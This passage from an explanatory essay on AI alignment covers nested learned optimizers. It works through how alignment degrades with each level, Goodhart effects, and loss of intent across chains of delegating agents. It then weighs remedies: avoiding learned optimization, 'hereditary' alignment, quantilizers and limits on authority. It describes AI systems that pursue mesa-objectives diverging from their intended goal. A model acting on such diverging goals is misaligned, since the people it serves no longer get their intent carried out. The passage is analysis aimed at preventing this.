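Now suppose an optimizer picks an option that scores 3 on its own criterion. If the scores are normally distributed, the option's average score on the base objective is 3 when that criterion is the base objective itself, 2.4 when it is the mesa-objective, and 1.92 when it is the second-level criterion. Misalignment at the first level lowers the score by 0.6, and misalignment at the second lowers it by a further 0.48. If the first level were perfectly aligned, the second would account for the whole loss, so a second level matters most when developers have succeeded in aligning the first.

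The errors need not be independent, so with two correlations of 0.8, the correlation between the top and bottom criteria can be anywhere from 0.28 to 1. In the maze, a network that aims for (10, 10) might by luck select a rule that heads for the nearest gap in the outer wall, because that rule did equally well on the record. If someone moved the exit, this second-level optimizer would still find it, although pursuing the mesa-objective would not lead there. Nothing in the selection makes this outcome more likely, however.

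*Embedded Agency* classifies losses like these as the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once they optimize for it. A stronger search can also reach unusual options for which the correlation no longer holds, and the loss can then be far greater than in the model.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation for chains of AI agents that delegate to one another. If each step loses a share ε of the user's intent, the share lost after k steps is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 3%, the loss is about 14% after five steps and 26% after ten. The 3% is assumed, not measured.

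### Avoiding learned optimizers, or making alignment hereditary

*Alignment Problems All the Way Down* concluded that developers should avoid learned optimization altogether. It also considered aligning the first optimizer and stopping it from creating others, or allowing more levels as long as each is aligned with the one above. Both approaches would require developers to predict and control a moderately competent optimizer, which might create another by mistake.

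Critics in the comments replied that capable systems need learned optimization. One wrote sarcastically that the way to avoid alignment failures from highly capable AI is evidently not to build it. Another argued that models that optimize will be much more powerful and useful than models that don't, so developers will build them even if advised not to. The author answered that AI might exceed humans in many important areas without any internal optimization.

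The critics have the stronger case. The Sokoban network developed a route planner that nobody had designed, so developers can't simply decide to leave optimization out. They also have no reliable test for it in a large model, and they now deliberately train language models to try several approaches and keep the best. In the 2023 note, the author largely agreed, writing that avoiding mesa-optimizers "just sounds like never building powerful AI". The author added that the post comes close to an important problem, robust delegation, which is how an agent can hand work to a more capable one and still have its own goals served. The post's argument about competence concerns that problem, so the retraction undermines it less than it undermines the post's advice.

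One commenter proposed making alignment hereditary. A model would create new optimizers using a technique that aligns each of them with the base objective and also teaches them the technique. Every level would aim at the base objective rather than at the objective of the level above, so in the simple model, a second-level criterion could have a correlation of 0.8 with the base objective instead of 0.64, and further levels would not lower it.

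The author doubted that this would be safe with current knowledge, because a model could have the right objective and still carry out the technique badly. Hubinger's problem of forwarding a safety guarantee is another form of this difficulty. An agent that uses a safe method also won't automatically build other agents that use it. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a quantilizer, which avoids extreme choices by picking at random from, say, the best 1% of a trusted set of options. A quantilizer has no particular reason to build other agents that choose this way.

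The proposal also covers only optimizers that the model creates through the technique. It would suit a model that writes a training script, since that model knows it is making something and can choose the loss function carefully. It would not help with a policy that happens to contain a search and is selected because it scores well.

Limits on authority apply whatever the new optimizer's goals are. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that each agent in a chain receive no wider authority than the agent that delegated to it, which limits the damage if intent is lost. Developers can enforce this through permissions on programs and separate agents, but not on an optimizer in the model's activations. Limits on the whole model still restrict anything inside it.
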